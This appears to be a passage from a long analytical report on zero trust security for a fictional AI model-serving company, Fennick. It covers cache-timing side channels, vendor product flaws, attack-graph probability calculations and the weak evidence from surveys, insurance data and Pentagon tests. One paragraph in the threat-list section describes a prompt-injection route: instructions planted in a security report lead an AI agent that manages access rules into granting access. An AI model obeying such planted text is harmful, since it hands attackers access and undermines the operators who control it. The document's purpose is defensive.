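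Fennick's large model and light traffic also favour the attacker. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference is clearest with long shared openings, large models, light traffic and slower GPUs. In busy systems, waiting times hide it. Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size, but they measured a commercial service whose traffic they couldn't control. Pennas and colleagues could set the request rate on their own machines.

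The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user, but researchers disagree about how much this slows responses. Gu and colleagues expected little slowdown because different people's prompts rarely share long openings. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separate caches raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as load rose. The slowdown probably depends on how much of each prompt comes from a common template.

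Two newer defences are designed to avoid this performance loss. CacheSolidarity lets users share stored work until it detects suspicious reuse of the same prompt opening, then isolates only that opening. Compared with separate caches, it allowed up to 70% more reuse and cut response times by up to 30%. Yan and Zhang's system counts how many different continuations users try after a sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays the answers so that stored and new prompts take about equally long. It reduced the success rate of three published attacks nearly to that of guessing, although it doesn't hide the results of the first few probes. Both sets of results come from the systems' own developers.

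Fennick doesn't need either system. If the first word normally appears after half a second, a 45% increase would add less than a quarter of a second. Fennick should give each employee a separate cache salt instead of one per department, since colleagues in the same department may handle claims that the others aren't allowed to read. A busy public service would gain much more from the newer methods.

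### When the checking system fails

So far every check has worked as intended, but an attacker can also go after the checks. Rose and colleagues list seven threats to zero trust architecture:

1. **Subverted decisions.** An administrator changes the rules without approval or makes a mistake, or an intruder takes over the policy administrator. The remedy is to log and audit every change.
2. **Denial of service.** An attacker floods or cuts off the policy server or gateway, and nobody can reach anything behind it. Copies in several locations reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.
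3. **Stolen credentials and insiders.** Narrow rights and contextual checks limit the damage.
4. **Limited visibility.** Monitoring tools can't read much of the encrypted traffic, although they can record who contacted whom.
5. **Stored information.** Logs and access rules show an intruder how the network works and which accounts are most valuable.
6. **Dependence on vendors.** If a supplier has a security failure, a company with all its rules in that supplier's format may be unable to switch quickly.
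7. **Automated administrators.** An attacker tricks a software agent that manages security into granting access, or steals its credentials.

The last item, written in 2020, anticipated a form of prompt injection five years before EchoLeak. If Fennick let an AI agent adjust the policy server's rules after reading security reports, someone could put instructions for the agent in a report. Fennick should let such an agent propose changes and leave the decision to an administrator.

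Zero trust itself creates some of these threats. The new design added a policy server to Fennick's network, and a failure there can stop 600 employees from working. The gateway could let requests through whenever the policy server is unavailable, but an attacker could then remove the checks by overloading it. Fennick would do better to keep a second policy server, though this costs more and adds another machine to protect. Mutual TLS keeps intruders from reading traffic, but it also keeps Fennick's monitoring server from inspecting it.

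### Flaws in zero trust products

Many companies buy zero trust network access, usually a cloud service that checks employees and their devices before connecting them to internal applications. David Cash and Richard Warren of the British security company AmberWolf presented flaws in three such products at the hacking conference DEF CON 33 in August 2025. In *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), they report bypassing logins and faking the hardware identifiers that some products use to recognise a company's devices. They also ran malicious servers that could execute code on computers connecting to them.

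The flaws differed by vendor. According to an article carried by CISO2CISO, Zscaler's service failed to verify the signatures on login tokens, so an attacker could forge one. Check Point's product contained fixed encryption keys that exposed customer data through diagnostic logs. Netskope's product had flaws that broke the separation between customers. Mobile ID World's *Critical Zero Trust Security Flaws Exposed at DEF CON 33* lists impersonating users in other organisations among the possible results.

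A forged token gives the policy engine an employee's name in the correct format, and the engine finds a rule that allows the request. The engine applies the rule correctly for that name, but the component that should have verified the name has failed. Fennick would have the same problem if the sidecar on gpu-1 accepted unsigned tokens.

Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* replies that such flaws are routine in software and don't discredit the underlying design, just as defective steel doesn't discredit the principles of skyscraper construction. Zero trust combines several controls so that the failure of one isn't catastrophic, and a company that relies on a single product has misunderstood it. Forrester also sees an advantage in cloud services, which the vendor can fix for all customers at once. Zscaler fixed its flaw on the day AmberWolf reported it, although it briefly returned a few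 days later.

Forrester is right that the flaws don't refute the design. Someone who forged a claims employee's token at Fennick would get 2,000 files and could query the model, but couldn't submit Ray jobs. Under the old design, an intruder on the serving network could reach all ten machines. But this defence depends on the controls failing separately. If one vendor supplies the login, the device check and the network rules, a single flaw may defeat all three. A forged administrator's token would also do far more damage than a claims employee's.

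Forrester concedes part of this, acknowledging that the flaws reveal "lingering implicit trust" because companies still depend on these products to enforce the rules reliably. It also accepts that attackers could have attacked thousands of companies at once. Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument, since Forrester popularised zero trust and sells research on it, and AmberWolf sells security testing.

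### What zero trust promised

Critics say vendors have promised more from zero trust than access control can deliver. Fennick still trusts its employees, the policy server and the text its model reads, although the usual slogan, "never trust, always verify", suggests that verification can replace trust. SANS's *Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access*, based on hands-on tests of five leading products, concludes that many fall short despite bold marketing claims.

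The academic evidence is also thin. *The Erosion of Cybersecurity Zero-Trust Principles Through Generative AI* (Xu, Gondal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that 98% had only partial or no real-world validation. That figure groups partly validated studies with unvalidated ones, so it doesn't show that the controls fail. The paper also argues that attackers can use AI to create false identities and imitate normal activity. This would weaken contextual checks, one of the better defences against stolen credentials. Certificates are less vulnerable, because a false identity doesn't give an attacker the private key needed to sign a message. The paper's conclusion that only a redesign around generative AI will keep up therefore seems too broad.

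Defenders answer that zero trust was always meant to limit damage, and the founding texts mostly support them. Rose and colleagues say that no organisation can eliminate cybersecurity risk and that zero trust can reduce it. But they also write that it "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally throughout the network". That is too strong, because an intruder on Fennick's gpu-3 can move to the other three GPU machines through connections that the rules allow.

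The defenders have the better argument about content, because none of NIST's seven tenets requires a policy engine to understand an email. EchoLeak shows why a company can't rely on zero trust alone, but it is a poor example of zero trust failing at its own task. NIST's tenets do, however, call for rules that consider unusual behaviour. If an account that normally opens 25 files a day downloaded 2,000 in an hour without an alert, Fennick's zero trust system would have failed by that standard.

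A common defence of zero trust is that companies implement it badly, as in Network World's *Zero trust isn’t broken, but most companies are doing it wrong* (2026). This may well be true, but it can be used to excuse any failure unless proponents specify in advance what a correct installation should achieve. Forrester's *Zero Trust Model*, a collection of the firm's research and posts, includes a warning that zero trust without real-world testing gives a false sense of security. Fennick can test the claim that zero trust limits damage by comparing what an intruder can reach from each machine before and after adding the checks.

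## Calculating how far an intruder can spread

By trying every port from every machine, Fennick can find out what an intruder could reach, but not how likely the intruder is to get there. Security researchers estimate that likelihood with a graph in which each machine is a point and each connection is an arrow from one machine to another. The number on each arrow is the probability that an intruder on the first machine can take over the second.

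An intruder who follows a route of several arrows has to succeed at every step, so the chance for the route is the product of the chances along it. Two steps with chances of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But several routes usually lead to the same target, and the intruder needs only one of them. If the routes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

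1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

In this formula, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the chances of success for three routes. Adding them would give too high a total, because more than one route can succeed at once.

### Three routes to the weight store

Suppose an intruder has taken over Fennick's notebook server and wants to copy the model from the weight store. Before segmentation there are three routes, with made-up chances:

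1. Connect straight to the weight store and exploit a flaw in its software (0.20).
2. Take over the tuning server (0.60) and use its access to the weight store (0.50), which gives 0.30.
3. Send a malicious question through the gateway that takes over vLLM on gpu-1 (0.20), then use gpu-1's key to the weight store (0.50), which gives 0.10.

All three fail with a chance of 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504, so the intruder succeeds with a chance of 0.496.

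Fennick then blocks the notebook server's connections to the weight store and the tuning server. A rule may contain a mistake, so suppose the probabilities for the first two routes fall to 0.02 and 0.03 instead of zero. The third stays at 0.10 because the data scientists can still query the model. The total probability falls to 0.144, a reduction of 71%.

Now suppose Fennick runs an outdated version of vLLM, and the chance of taking it over is 0.60 instead of 0.20. The third route then has a chance of 0.30. The same segmentation achieves much less:

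| | Permitted route at 0.10 | Permitted route at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total before segmentation | 0.496 | 0.608 |
| Total after segmentation | 0.144 | 0.335 |
| Reduction | 71% | 45% |
| Total if the blocks never failed | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Better blocks on the other two routes could lower the total from 0.335 to no less than 0.30, so Fennick should work on the permitted route next. It could update vLLM, or let gpu-1 read from the weight store only while it loads a model. If the second measure cut the probability of the last step from 0.50 to 0.10, the total would fall from 0.335 to 0.106. The intruder could still collect the weights from GPU memory, but that is a different target and needs its own calculation.

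The method is older than most writing on zero trust. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) applies it to an example network with a web server, a database and office workstations. An attacker can reach the database through the web server, with a chance of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or through a workstation. With both routes open, the chance that an attacker compromises the database is 0.47. Blocking the workstations' access to the database leaves only the permitted route through the web server and lowers the chance to 0.12.

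In their figures, the benefit of a fix also depends on which other fixes are already in place. Patching the web server first would lower the risk to the database only from 0.47 to 0.43, but after the workstations lose access, the same patch would lower it from 0.12 to 0.

### When routes are not independent

The formula for independent routes would give about 0.51 for that database, not 0.47. Both routes end with the same attack on the database software, so if it fails from the web server, it will probably fail from a workstation too. The second route therefore helps the attacker less than it would if the routes were independent.

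At Fennick, this could remove the entire benefit of segmentation. Suppose success depends only on the intruder's skill, and anyone who can manage a harder route can also manage the easier ones. The chance of reaching the weight store is then the chance of succeeding on the easiest route. That is the permitted route, at 0.30 both before and after segmentation.

A shared password has the opposite effect when it works for two steps of the same route. If one administrator password opens both the tuning server and the weight store, an intruder who used it for the first step is almost certain to manage the second. The chance of success by that route rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and the total chance before segmentation rises from 0.496 to 0.712.

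A shared software flaw also makes the worst case more likely. Suppose an intruder on gpu-1 has a 0.5 chance of taking over each of the three workers, or 1.5 workers on average. If the three attacks are independent, the chance of losing all three workers is 0.125. But the workers run the same software, so an attack that works on one should work on all, which raises that chance to 0.5. The average is still 1.5, so an operator who looks only at the average would miss the difference.

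Researchers know about this problem but often accept it. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on choosing network defences, explains that accounting for probabilities that depend on each other makes the calculation much harder. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) recommends models that track which steps depend on each other, but these require an operator to know the dependencies.

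### A score for the whole network

The Fennick example has one starting point and one target. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, extend the method to every pair of machines and produce two scores:

- Lateral-movement susceptibility (LMS) is the average chance that an intruder on one machine can take over another within a chosen number of steps.
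- The blast-radius estimate (BRE) is the average share of the network that an intruder takes over, counting the machine where the attack starts.

Each type of connection gets a "pivot potential", the chance that an intruder can use it to move on. Remote-control services such as SSH and Windows Remote Desktop get high values because someone with a stolen password can log in and run commands, while database connections get low values. The intruder's first step counts as certain wherever a connection exists, and the pivot potentials apply only from the second step.

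Tyagi and Murugesan's main example has a web server, an application server and a database. Within two steps, the LMS is 0.55 and the BRE is 70%. They attribute the high BRE to the connection from the application server back to the web server, which has a pivot potential of 0.9. But setting that value to zero would not change either score, because the connection only matters as a first step. Most of the LMS comes from counting the three direct connections as certain.

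The scores also depend too much on the chosen number of steps. The only route from the web server to the database goes through the application server and has a 0.3 chance of success. Allowing a third step adds no new route, but the formula raises the chance to 0.51 because it counts the same route as a second attempt. With ten steps, the chance reaches 0.96. An operator could perhaps use LMS to compare two designs at the same small number of steps, but shouldn't treat it as a real probability.

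A second example has four machines, and its figures don't follow the rule about first steps. Tyagi and Murugesan give a workstation a 0.02 chance of reaching a database and a 0.9 chance of reaching the machine that manages logins. Under their rule, the chances would be 0.2 and 1, but the login machine is the more urgent problem with either set of figures.

Tyagi and Murugesan invented both test networks and assigned the pivot potentials rather than measuring them. The abstract reports that removing high-potential connections lowered the scores most across "anonymized enterprise snapshots", but the paper gives no scores for any real company. They describe one company, where Remote Desktop linked nearly every pair of machines and a specialised application linked very few, and acknowledge that this is not a statistical study. Both work for ColorTokens, which sells microsegmentation. Their advice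 to restrict remote-control services is sensible, but the scores can't confirm it because they assumed from the start that these services are dangerous.

They admit that one stolen credential can break the independence assumption, and suggest using the intruder's chance of success by the easiest route instead. This bound, which they call conservative, is optimistic for a defender because it gives the lowest estimate of the risk.

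### An estimate for small firms

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane, 2026) uses more real data. A Bayesian network is a graph in which the points are events or conditions instead of machines, and the arrows show how one affects the chance of another. The paper's network connects attacks, their targets, zero trust controls, and obstacles such as cost.

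The analysis uses 1,486 incidents from a commercial database of about 137,000 cyber incidents. All 1,486 were at US firms with up to 1,500 employees, a range that includes Fennick. Insiders accounted for 713 incidents, attacks with credentials for 510, lost or stolen property for 156 and phishing for 48. Industry surveys supplied rough figures for the share of small firms that use each control, such as 35% for multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity).

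The researchers had no comparable data on how well the controls work. They chose ranges of plausible values, based on their own knowledge and published guidance, and ran simulations to combine them. The results were as follows:

| Scenario | Chance of a data breach | "Risk magnitude" |
|---|---|---|
| Current use of controls | 71% | 63% |
| All nine security tools in place | not reported | 49% |
| All four groups of controls fully active | 40% | 40% |

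The 71% doesn't mean that seven in ten small firms will have a breach. The database contains only firms that had an incident, so the model's 48% for insider attacks is their share of recorded incidents, not a firm's chance of suffering one. The model also doesn't specify a period, such as a year. The reductions are more useful than the absolute figures, but they depend directly on the assumed strength of the controls.

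The study is also unclear about which controls to buy first. When the researchers added security tools one group at a time, the data tools lowered the risk most, from 58% to 49%. When they activated whole groups of controls in a different order, identity controls lowered it most, from 55% to 40%. In both cases, whichever of the two they added later had the larger effect. This is probably the same pattern as with the web server patch, where closing one route matters more once the others are closed.

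Abdelmagid and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data and describe their assumptions in detail. But they leave out network controls, which they considered too complex for most small firms to run themselves, so their result doesn't estimate the effect of segmentation. Their model also doesn't represent an intruder's movement from machine to machine.

### What an operator would have to measure

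The three studies rely mostly on assumed chances. Singhal and Ou convert the public difficulty rating of each software flaw into 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and ask administrators to estimate how likely employees are to visit a malicious page. The operator of a serving network would need better inputs:

| Input | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Which machines can connect | Test every pair, in both directions |
| What each connection allows | Test each port and operation, and check the RDMA links separately |
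| Which credentials each machine holds | Search its files, settings and memory |
| What the machines have in common | List shared passwords, software versions and administrators |
| The chance of success at each step | Repeat penetration tests |

The first input is the easiest to measure. A network of 15 machines has 15 × 14 = 210 directed pairs, so a script can test them all. For large networks, Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, calculates that testing 97 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate the share of blocked pairs to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. Repeating this test can show, with little effort, that rules have loosened over time. But the measure leaves out routes with several steps and counts a connection limited to one port the same as an unrestricted one. A sample can also miss rare openings. Even if none of the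 97 pairs connects, Dube calculates that up to 1.5% of all pairs could still be open, which in a network of 1,000 machines is nearly 7,500 pairs.

Records of past traffic are a poor substitute for these tests. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) reports that researchers typically build their graphs from remote login records or network traffic. Such records omit connections that an intruder could use but nobody has used yet, such as allowed connections to emergency management ports. Login records would also miss jobs sent to a Ray cluster that requires no login. *Hopper* (2021) notes that a login record doesn't always show who actually logged in, because an intruder may have switched to another person's account.

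Researchers have mapped credentials in office networks. *D2M* (2020) records the latest credential stored on each machine, and *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) maps which machines an intruder could enter using local administrator accounts from other machines. Mapping credentials the same way at Fennick would show whether the launcher had copied gpu-1's key for the weight store to the other GPU machines.

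The chance of success at each step is the hardest input to measure. If testers try to break into the weight store 20 times and succeed four times, the best estimate is 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. With that range for the first route and the original values for the others, Fennick's total before segmentation could range from 0.41 to 0.65. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and the chance can change quickly when someone publishes a new flaw in vLLM.

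Fennick can still use the graph to choose between designs. After segmentation, the permitted route is the largest remaining risk whether its chance is 0.10 or 0.30, as long as the blocks on the other two routes work reasonably well. An operator should try a range of values for every uncertain chance and rely only on conclusions that hold across those ranges.

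## What surveys, insurance data and security tests show

Evidence from real networks could replace the assumed probabilities in an attack graph. Organisations have produced many figures on zero trust, but most cover how many organisations have adopted it or how well they think it works, and very few cover what happened to an intruder.

### A 63% reduction in simulated breaches

The most impressive figures come from the weakest evidence. Dotse, Sebuabe and colleagues call their 2025 paper, *Zero Trust Architecture Implementation in Enterprise Networks*, the first large-scale empirical analysis of its kind, but its data are synthetic, generated by a model. The paper compares zero trust with traditional security across 300 "enterprise instances" in four industries, and reports that zero trust reduced successful breaches by 63%, annual incidents by 75% and financial losses by 78%.

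Dotse and colleagues used synthetic companies, and those with zero trust have fewer breaches only if the model is set up that way. They describe their modelling as validated, which might mean that the synthetic companies resemble real ones in some respects, but validating the effect of zero trust requires first measuring it in real companies.

The statistical tests by Dotse and colleagues don't solve this problem. The paper reports that chance would produce such differences less than once in a thousand times, which only confirms that the model treats the two groups differently. It also reports effect sizes above 2, meaning the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If the results follow a bell curve, the average company with zero trust does better than about 98% of the traditional ones. A gap that wide would be surprising among real companies, which also differ in size,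 staff and luck. The 63% figure is therefore not a sound basis for justifying a purchase.

### What security managers report

The research firm Gartner (2024) announced that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partly adopted a zero trust strategy. In late 2023 it had surveyed 303 security leaders, all from organisations that had adopted zero trust or planned to. Gartner doesn't state in the announcement whether the 63% comes from those 303 answers. If it does, it is too high for the world as a whole, because the sample leaves out organisations with no plans to adopt zero trust.

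Gartner also states that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organisation's environment and mitigates a quarter or less of its overall risk. The coverage figure is based on a survey question about plans: 16% of respondents expected to cover at least three quarters of their environment, and 11% expected to cover less than a tenth. The risk figure seems to be a judgement, because the announcement presents it as a statement by John Watts, a Gartner analyst, and gives no method of measurement. Readers could easily mistake it for a survey result because Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) lists it among the key findings.

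Watts's figure is a judgement about all the risks an organisation faces, many of which are outside the scope of access control. It therefore doesn't mean that zero trust stops only a quarter of the attacks it is designed to stop.

Better data may already exist. Of the organisations that had adopted zero trust, 79% had measures of progress, and 89% of those (about 70% of all adopters) had measures of risk. Watts suggests a suitable outcome to measure, a reduction in how far malware moves through a network. Gartner's announcement doesn't include results from any of these measures. It does report that 56% of respondents were pursuing zero trust mainly because it is cited as an industry best practice, so the popularity of zero trust is poor evidence that it works.

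A newer survey has similar limits. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), produced with HPE, found that 82% of organisations considered "universal" zero trust network access essential, but only 17% had fully implemented it. They rated the effectiveness of their zero trust efforts at 6 out of 10. HPE sells networking and security products, so it benefits from a large gap between what companies want and what they have. The rating is also hard to interpret, because a manager can give one without ever having tested the network from a compromised laptop.

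### Gartner's forecasts for 2026

Gartner also made predictions about 2026 that should be checkable by now. In January, Gartner (2023) predicted that 10% of large enterprises would have a "mature and measurable" zero trust programme by 2026, up from less than 1%. It also predicted that through 2026 more than half of cyberattacks would target areas that zero trust controls don't cover and can't mitigate. The following March, Gartner (2024) added that 75% of US federal agencies would fail to implement zero trust policies through 2026, for lack of money and expertise.

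With less than a month of 2026 left, there is still no good way to check any of these forecasts. Checking the 10% would require a count of large enterprises that meet Gartner's definition of maturity. The 17% from Cybersecurity Insiders is not a substitute because it concerns one type of product, and respondents decided for themselves what "fully implemented" meant.

Whether Gartner's forecast about attacks is right depends on what counts as an attack. Elzer and colleagues' decoy servers received thousands of requests a day. If each hostile probe of a public server counts, probes would outnumber all other attacks and Gartner would probably be right. If only successful breaches count, a researcher would need to know which controls each victim had to test the forecast. Gartner correctly identified public interfaces and the manipulation of employees as attractive to attackers, but that doesn't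 establish their share of all attacks.

*IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that four of 24 major Pentagon IT business programmes had no plan to implement zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline. GAO checked questionnaire answers against documents, which makes this better evidence than an ordinary survey. It is still limited evidence of federal progress, because having a plan doesn't show that a programme will carry it out, and the audit covers programmes in one department, whereas Gartner's forecast was about whole agencies.

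### Better-run companies adopt more controls

One way to measure the effect of security controls is to ask companies which controls they use and what incidents they have had. Aiello's doctoral dissertation, *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2024), took roughly this approach with a questionnaire. For example, it compares reports of unauthorised access with the use of software that searches cloud accounts for unsafe settings. Aiello used such answers to build a four-level scale of zero trust maturity.

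This is an improvement on synthetic data, but because of confounding, a link between controls and incidents doesn't show that the controls prevented anything. Companies with skilled staff and enough money are more likely to adopt zero trust, and they also patch faster, keep better backups and train their employees, all of which reduce breaches.

Suppose there are 100 well-run companies and 100 badly run ones. Each year 5% of the well-run companies and 20% of the badly run ones have a breach, and zero trust makes no difference to either group. If 80 of the well-run companies adopt it but only 20 of the others do, the results look like this:

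| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Total breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero trust | 80 companies, 4 breaches | 20 companies, 4 breaches | 8 in 100 |
| Without zero trust | 20 companies, 1 breach | 80 companies, 16 breaches | 17 in 100 |

The companies with zero trust have 53% fewer breaches, although zero trust did not cause the difference. Comparing well-run companies only with each other would show this, since 5% of them have a breach with or without zero trust. But a researcher would need to measure how well-run each company is, and a short questionnaire is unlikely to capture that.

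Other errors make zero trust look worse than it is. A company that starts logging every request will discover intrusions it used to miss, so it may record more of them even as its security improves. Some companies buy new controls because they have just had a breach. If a survey measures both at the same time, its results will link zero trust with breaches that came before it.

### Losses that zero trust might have prevented

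Insurance data avoid some of these problems because an insurer knows what an incident cost. In June 2025 Zscaler, which sells zero trust services, published a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The study estimated that zero trust could have lowered insured cyber losses by up to 31%, assuming the companies otherwise had good basic security.

The estimated reduction in losses comes from taking past incidents with real losses and judging which ones zero trust could have stopped or limited. This is a reasonable way to identify where the controls might help, but it does not show that companies lost less money after installing them.

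One is that real installations contain mistakes. Another is that intruders change their route. An intruder who can no longer connect from Fennick's notebook server to the weight store may still get there by attacking vLLM through the gateway. Suppose an insurer paid out $100 million and analysts judge that zero trust could have prevented $31 million of it. If the controls work as intended for only 80% of those losses, and a quarter of the blocked intruders cause the same damage by another route, the saving falls:

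$31 million × 0.80 × 0.75 = $18.6 million

That is 19% of the total. The two percentages are invented, but they show why 31% is best read as an upper limit. The saving would shrink further if a policy server failure stopped a company from working and led to a separate claim.

The assumption about basic security also matters, because if many of the companies with large losses had neglected patches or backups, part of the 31% could come from fixing those problems. Insured losses are also an incomplete measure for a company that serves models, because cyber insurance commonly excludes the lost value of stolen trade secrets, which could include model weights.

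Insurers could produce much stronger evidence, because they often ask about security controls when a company applies for cover and later see its claims. They could compare claims from customers with and without zero trust that are similar in size, industry and basic security, or track the same customers' claims before and after they adopt it. Marsh McLennan's estimate is a good reason to do such a study but can't replace it.

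### What the US Navy tested

Security tests are stronger evidence than surveys because testers try to break in. The best-known zero trust test involved Flank Speed, the US Navy's unclassified cloud service for office work, built on Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365. Turner (2024), a technologist at the Department of the Navy, reports that it has more than 560,000 users.

The Pentagon divides zero trust into 152 "activities", such as keeping an inventory of users or dividing a network into small zones. It wants its organisations to complete 91 of these, the target level, by fiscal year 2027, and classes the other 61 as advanced. An assessment in summer 2023 tested Flank Speed against the target activities. For a larger assessment in spring 2024, a team prepared for two months and then spent a month testing all 152. Flank Speed passed all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

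Both were purple team assessments, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together. Comparing what the attackers did with what the defenders noticed is a good way to find and fix gaps, but this method is less suited to showing how the defenders would cope with a surprise attack.

Turner doesn't list the attacks the team tried or report how many succeeded. The result of 151 out of 152 counts activities delivered from the Pentagon's list, so it doesn't mean that Flank Speed stopped 99% of attacks. Some activities probably matter far more than others, and an intruder may need only one gap.

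The test wasn't fully independent either. The Pentagon's zero trust office, which exists to promote adoption, sponsored it, and the participants included Microsoft and the Navy organisations that built, operate and defend Flank Speed. The research organisation MITRE and two Army testing groups also took part. Both the zero trust office and Microsoft had an interest in a good result. Randy Resnick, who led the office, said the result showed that zero trust works very effectively against the latest attacks, and Microsoft (2025) later discussed the test as an example for other government bodies.

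The test of Flank Speed also had no comparison. The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch in 2021, so there was no earlier version without zero trust. The same team could have attacked one of the Navy's older networks for a month, which would have given some idea of how much the new design helped.

Flank Speed was also unusual among the zero trust office's trials. DoD CIO's *Zero Trust PfMO Newsletter* (2024) reported that the office had funded 20 trials. An official told DefenseScoop that the office had put together 18 in 2024, completed three and assessed only Flank Speed. The official also said that testers can't assess zero trust the way they would run a normal red team test, and that the office was finalising a standard.

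*DoD Implements Zero Trust With Comprehensive Evaluation*, published by the military technology association AFCEA, reports that the office's new process begins with more than 200 questions about a system's design. Purple teams then attack and defend the system for three weeks to a month. Resnick argued that a supplier would have to lie in many answers to distort the results. The long attack is more useful than the questions, since a supplier can also be mistaken about its own design.

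### Why an office cloud is a poor guide to a GPU cluster

Most of what Flank Speed does resembles the first part of a request at Fennick. A person logs in from a managed device and asks for an email, a file or an application, and the service checks both the person and the device. The good result suggests a very large organisation can run these checks without making the service unusable.

Fennick's hardest problem comes later, when gpu-1 sends instructions to the other GPU machines. Office work has no close equivalent to Ray jobs or RDMA traffic. Microsoft also maintains the servers behind Flank Speed, while Fennick has to configure its own. An assessment designed around employees and their documents could easily miss a worker that accepts unsigned instructions.

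The Navy also benefited from building from scratch, because it could include zero trust in every part of the design, whereas Fennick is adding it to serving software whose developers assumed a trusted network. A company that already runs a cluster can expect more exceptions, each a possible route for an intruder.

### What the Pentagon's independent testers found

The Pentagon has an office for independent testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to Congress every year. Its red teams imitate real adversaries during military exercises, so its findings are better evidence of how defences perform under attack. They are also less favourable:

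| Fiscal year | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2022 | In 49 assessments, partial zero trust seemed able to help if trained defenders supported it. Least privilege and segmentation remained difficult. |
| 2023 | Perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed. Red teams that got inside were generally successful. |
| 2024 | Thunderdome, a zero trust system for Pentagon networks, had received only an early cyber assessment. |
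| 2025 | Testers carried out one realistic test across the department's IT modernisation projects, which include zero trust. DOT&E was too short of staff to observe it. |

The finding for 2023 in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* supports the case against relying on a perimeter, which was also a weakness of Fennick's original network. But it isn't evidence that zero trust fixes the weakness, because DOT&E had not yet seen a complete installation with segmentation, encryption, continuous login checks and the other main elements.

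The best evidence for zero trust comes from the 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. At two or more military commands, red teams couldn't break in, or couldn't move around after being given access to the network. DOT&E attributes this to the commands' work to harden their headquarters networks, but doesn't say how much of that work was zero trust. It also reports good outcomes from combinations of zero trust measures.

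Confounding is a problem here as well. DOT&E identifies trained defenders as the most critical factor in surviving an attack, and its main claim about partial zero trust applies only where such defenders are present. In 2023 it praised some well-defended parts of the network that used zero trust principles, but these had been through several rounds of testing and improvement. Any of these factors could explain why the red teams struggled. Fennick has two administrators and nobody on duty at night, so it might get much less benefit from the same controls.

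Most red-team exercises last one or two weeks, the rules often forbid realistic damage, and DOT&E considers its teams too small and poorly equipped to imitate the most advanced adversaries. A network that stops these teams might not stop a hostile state. A red team's success is more informative than its failure, because a stronger attacker would probably succeed too.

### Two accounts of Thunderdome

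Thunderdome, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs, shows how much a checklist can differ from a realistic test. In 2025 the agency's deputy director announced that Thunderdome had met all 152 zero trust activities. AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* reports that red teams and third parties took part in the testing.

DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, from its report for fiscal year 2024, found that Thunderdome, the Defense Information Systems Agency's zero trust system, had not undergone the operationally realistic testing needed to judge its effectiveness. The agency was already using it on unclassified networks and planned to fund such tests the following year. But according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the only realistic test of the Defense Department's IT modernisation projects that year was of an office cloud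 service.

Both accounts can be correct, because a system can have all 152 features without anyone having tested whether it protects real work from a determined attacker. DOT&E warns that deploying untested projects creates an operational risk, and its standard is the better one for judging effectiveness.

In 2022 and 2023, DOT&E complained that cloud companies didn't let the military independently test company-owned infrastructure. DOT&E issued a report on Flank Speed's zero trust environment in April 2024, but its public list of reports gives only the title, so outsiders can't compare this independent assessment of the Navy's success with the 151 activities.

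### No trial on a model-serving network

No published study appears to measure how zero trust affects intruders in a model-serving network, either before and after its introduction or against a comparison group. Arceo and Narsing's test of permission filters had a proper comparison but covered only one control. Elzer and colleagues observed real attackers, but not inside a network. The studies of service meshes and encrypted GPUs measure the overhead of protection but not its benefit.

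Even without a study, it is clear how some of the controls work. If a network policy blocks the only connection between two machines, an intruder can't use that connection. But nobody has measured how much difference the controls make together in a network with shared software, forgotten exceptions and an intruder who looks for another way in.

### A study that companies could run

Real breaches would be the most convincing outcome, but they are too rare to study in a reasonable time. Suppose 4% of serving networks have a serious breach each year, and zero trust halves that to 2%. A standard formula gives the number of networks needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

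n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the breach rates without and with zero trust. If p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.02, n is about 1,140 networks in each group, so the study would need to follow about 2,280 networks for a year.

A study of deliberate attacks can be far smaller because every network gets attacked. Suppose testers who start inside reach the model weights in 70% of ordinary clusters and 30% of protected ones. The formula then gives 21 clusters per group. With 24 in each, to allow for tests that fail for technical reasons, the study could go like this:

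1. Researchers build 48 identical clusters on rented machines, each with a gateway, a head node, three workers, a weight store and a notebook server. A small model is enough, because it can use the same serving software and open the same ports as a large one.
2. They place false customer files, credentials and model weights in each cluster.
3. They choose 24 clusters at random and add the full set of zero trust controls. The rest keep a firewall and the software's default settings. All 48 get the same patches and the same monitoring, so better maintenance can't explain the result.
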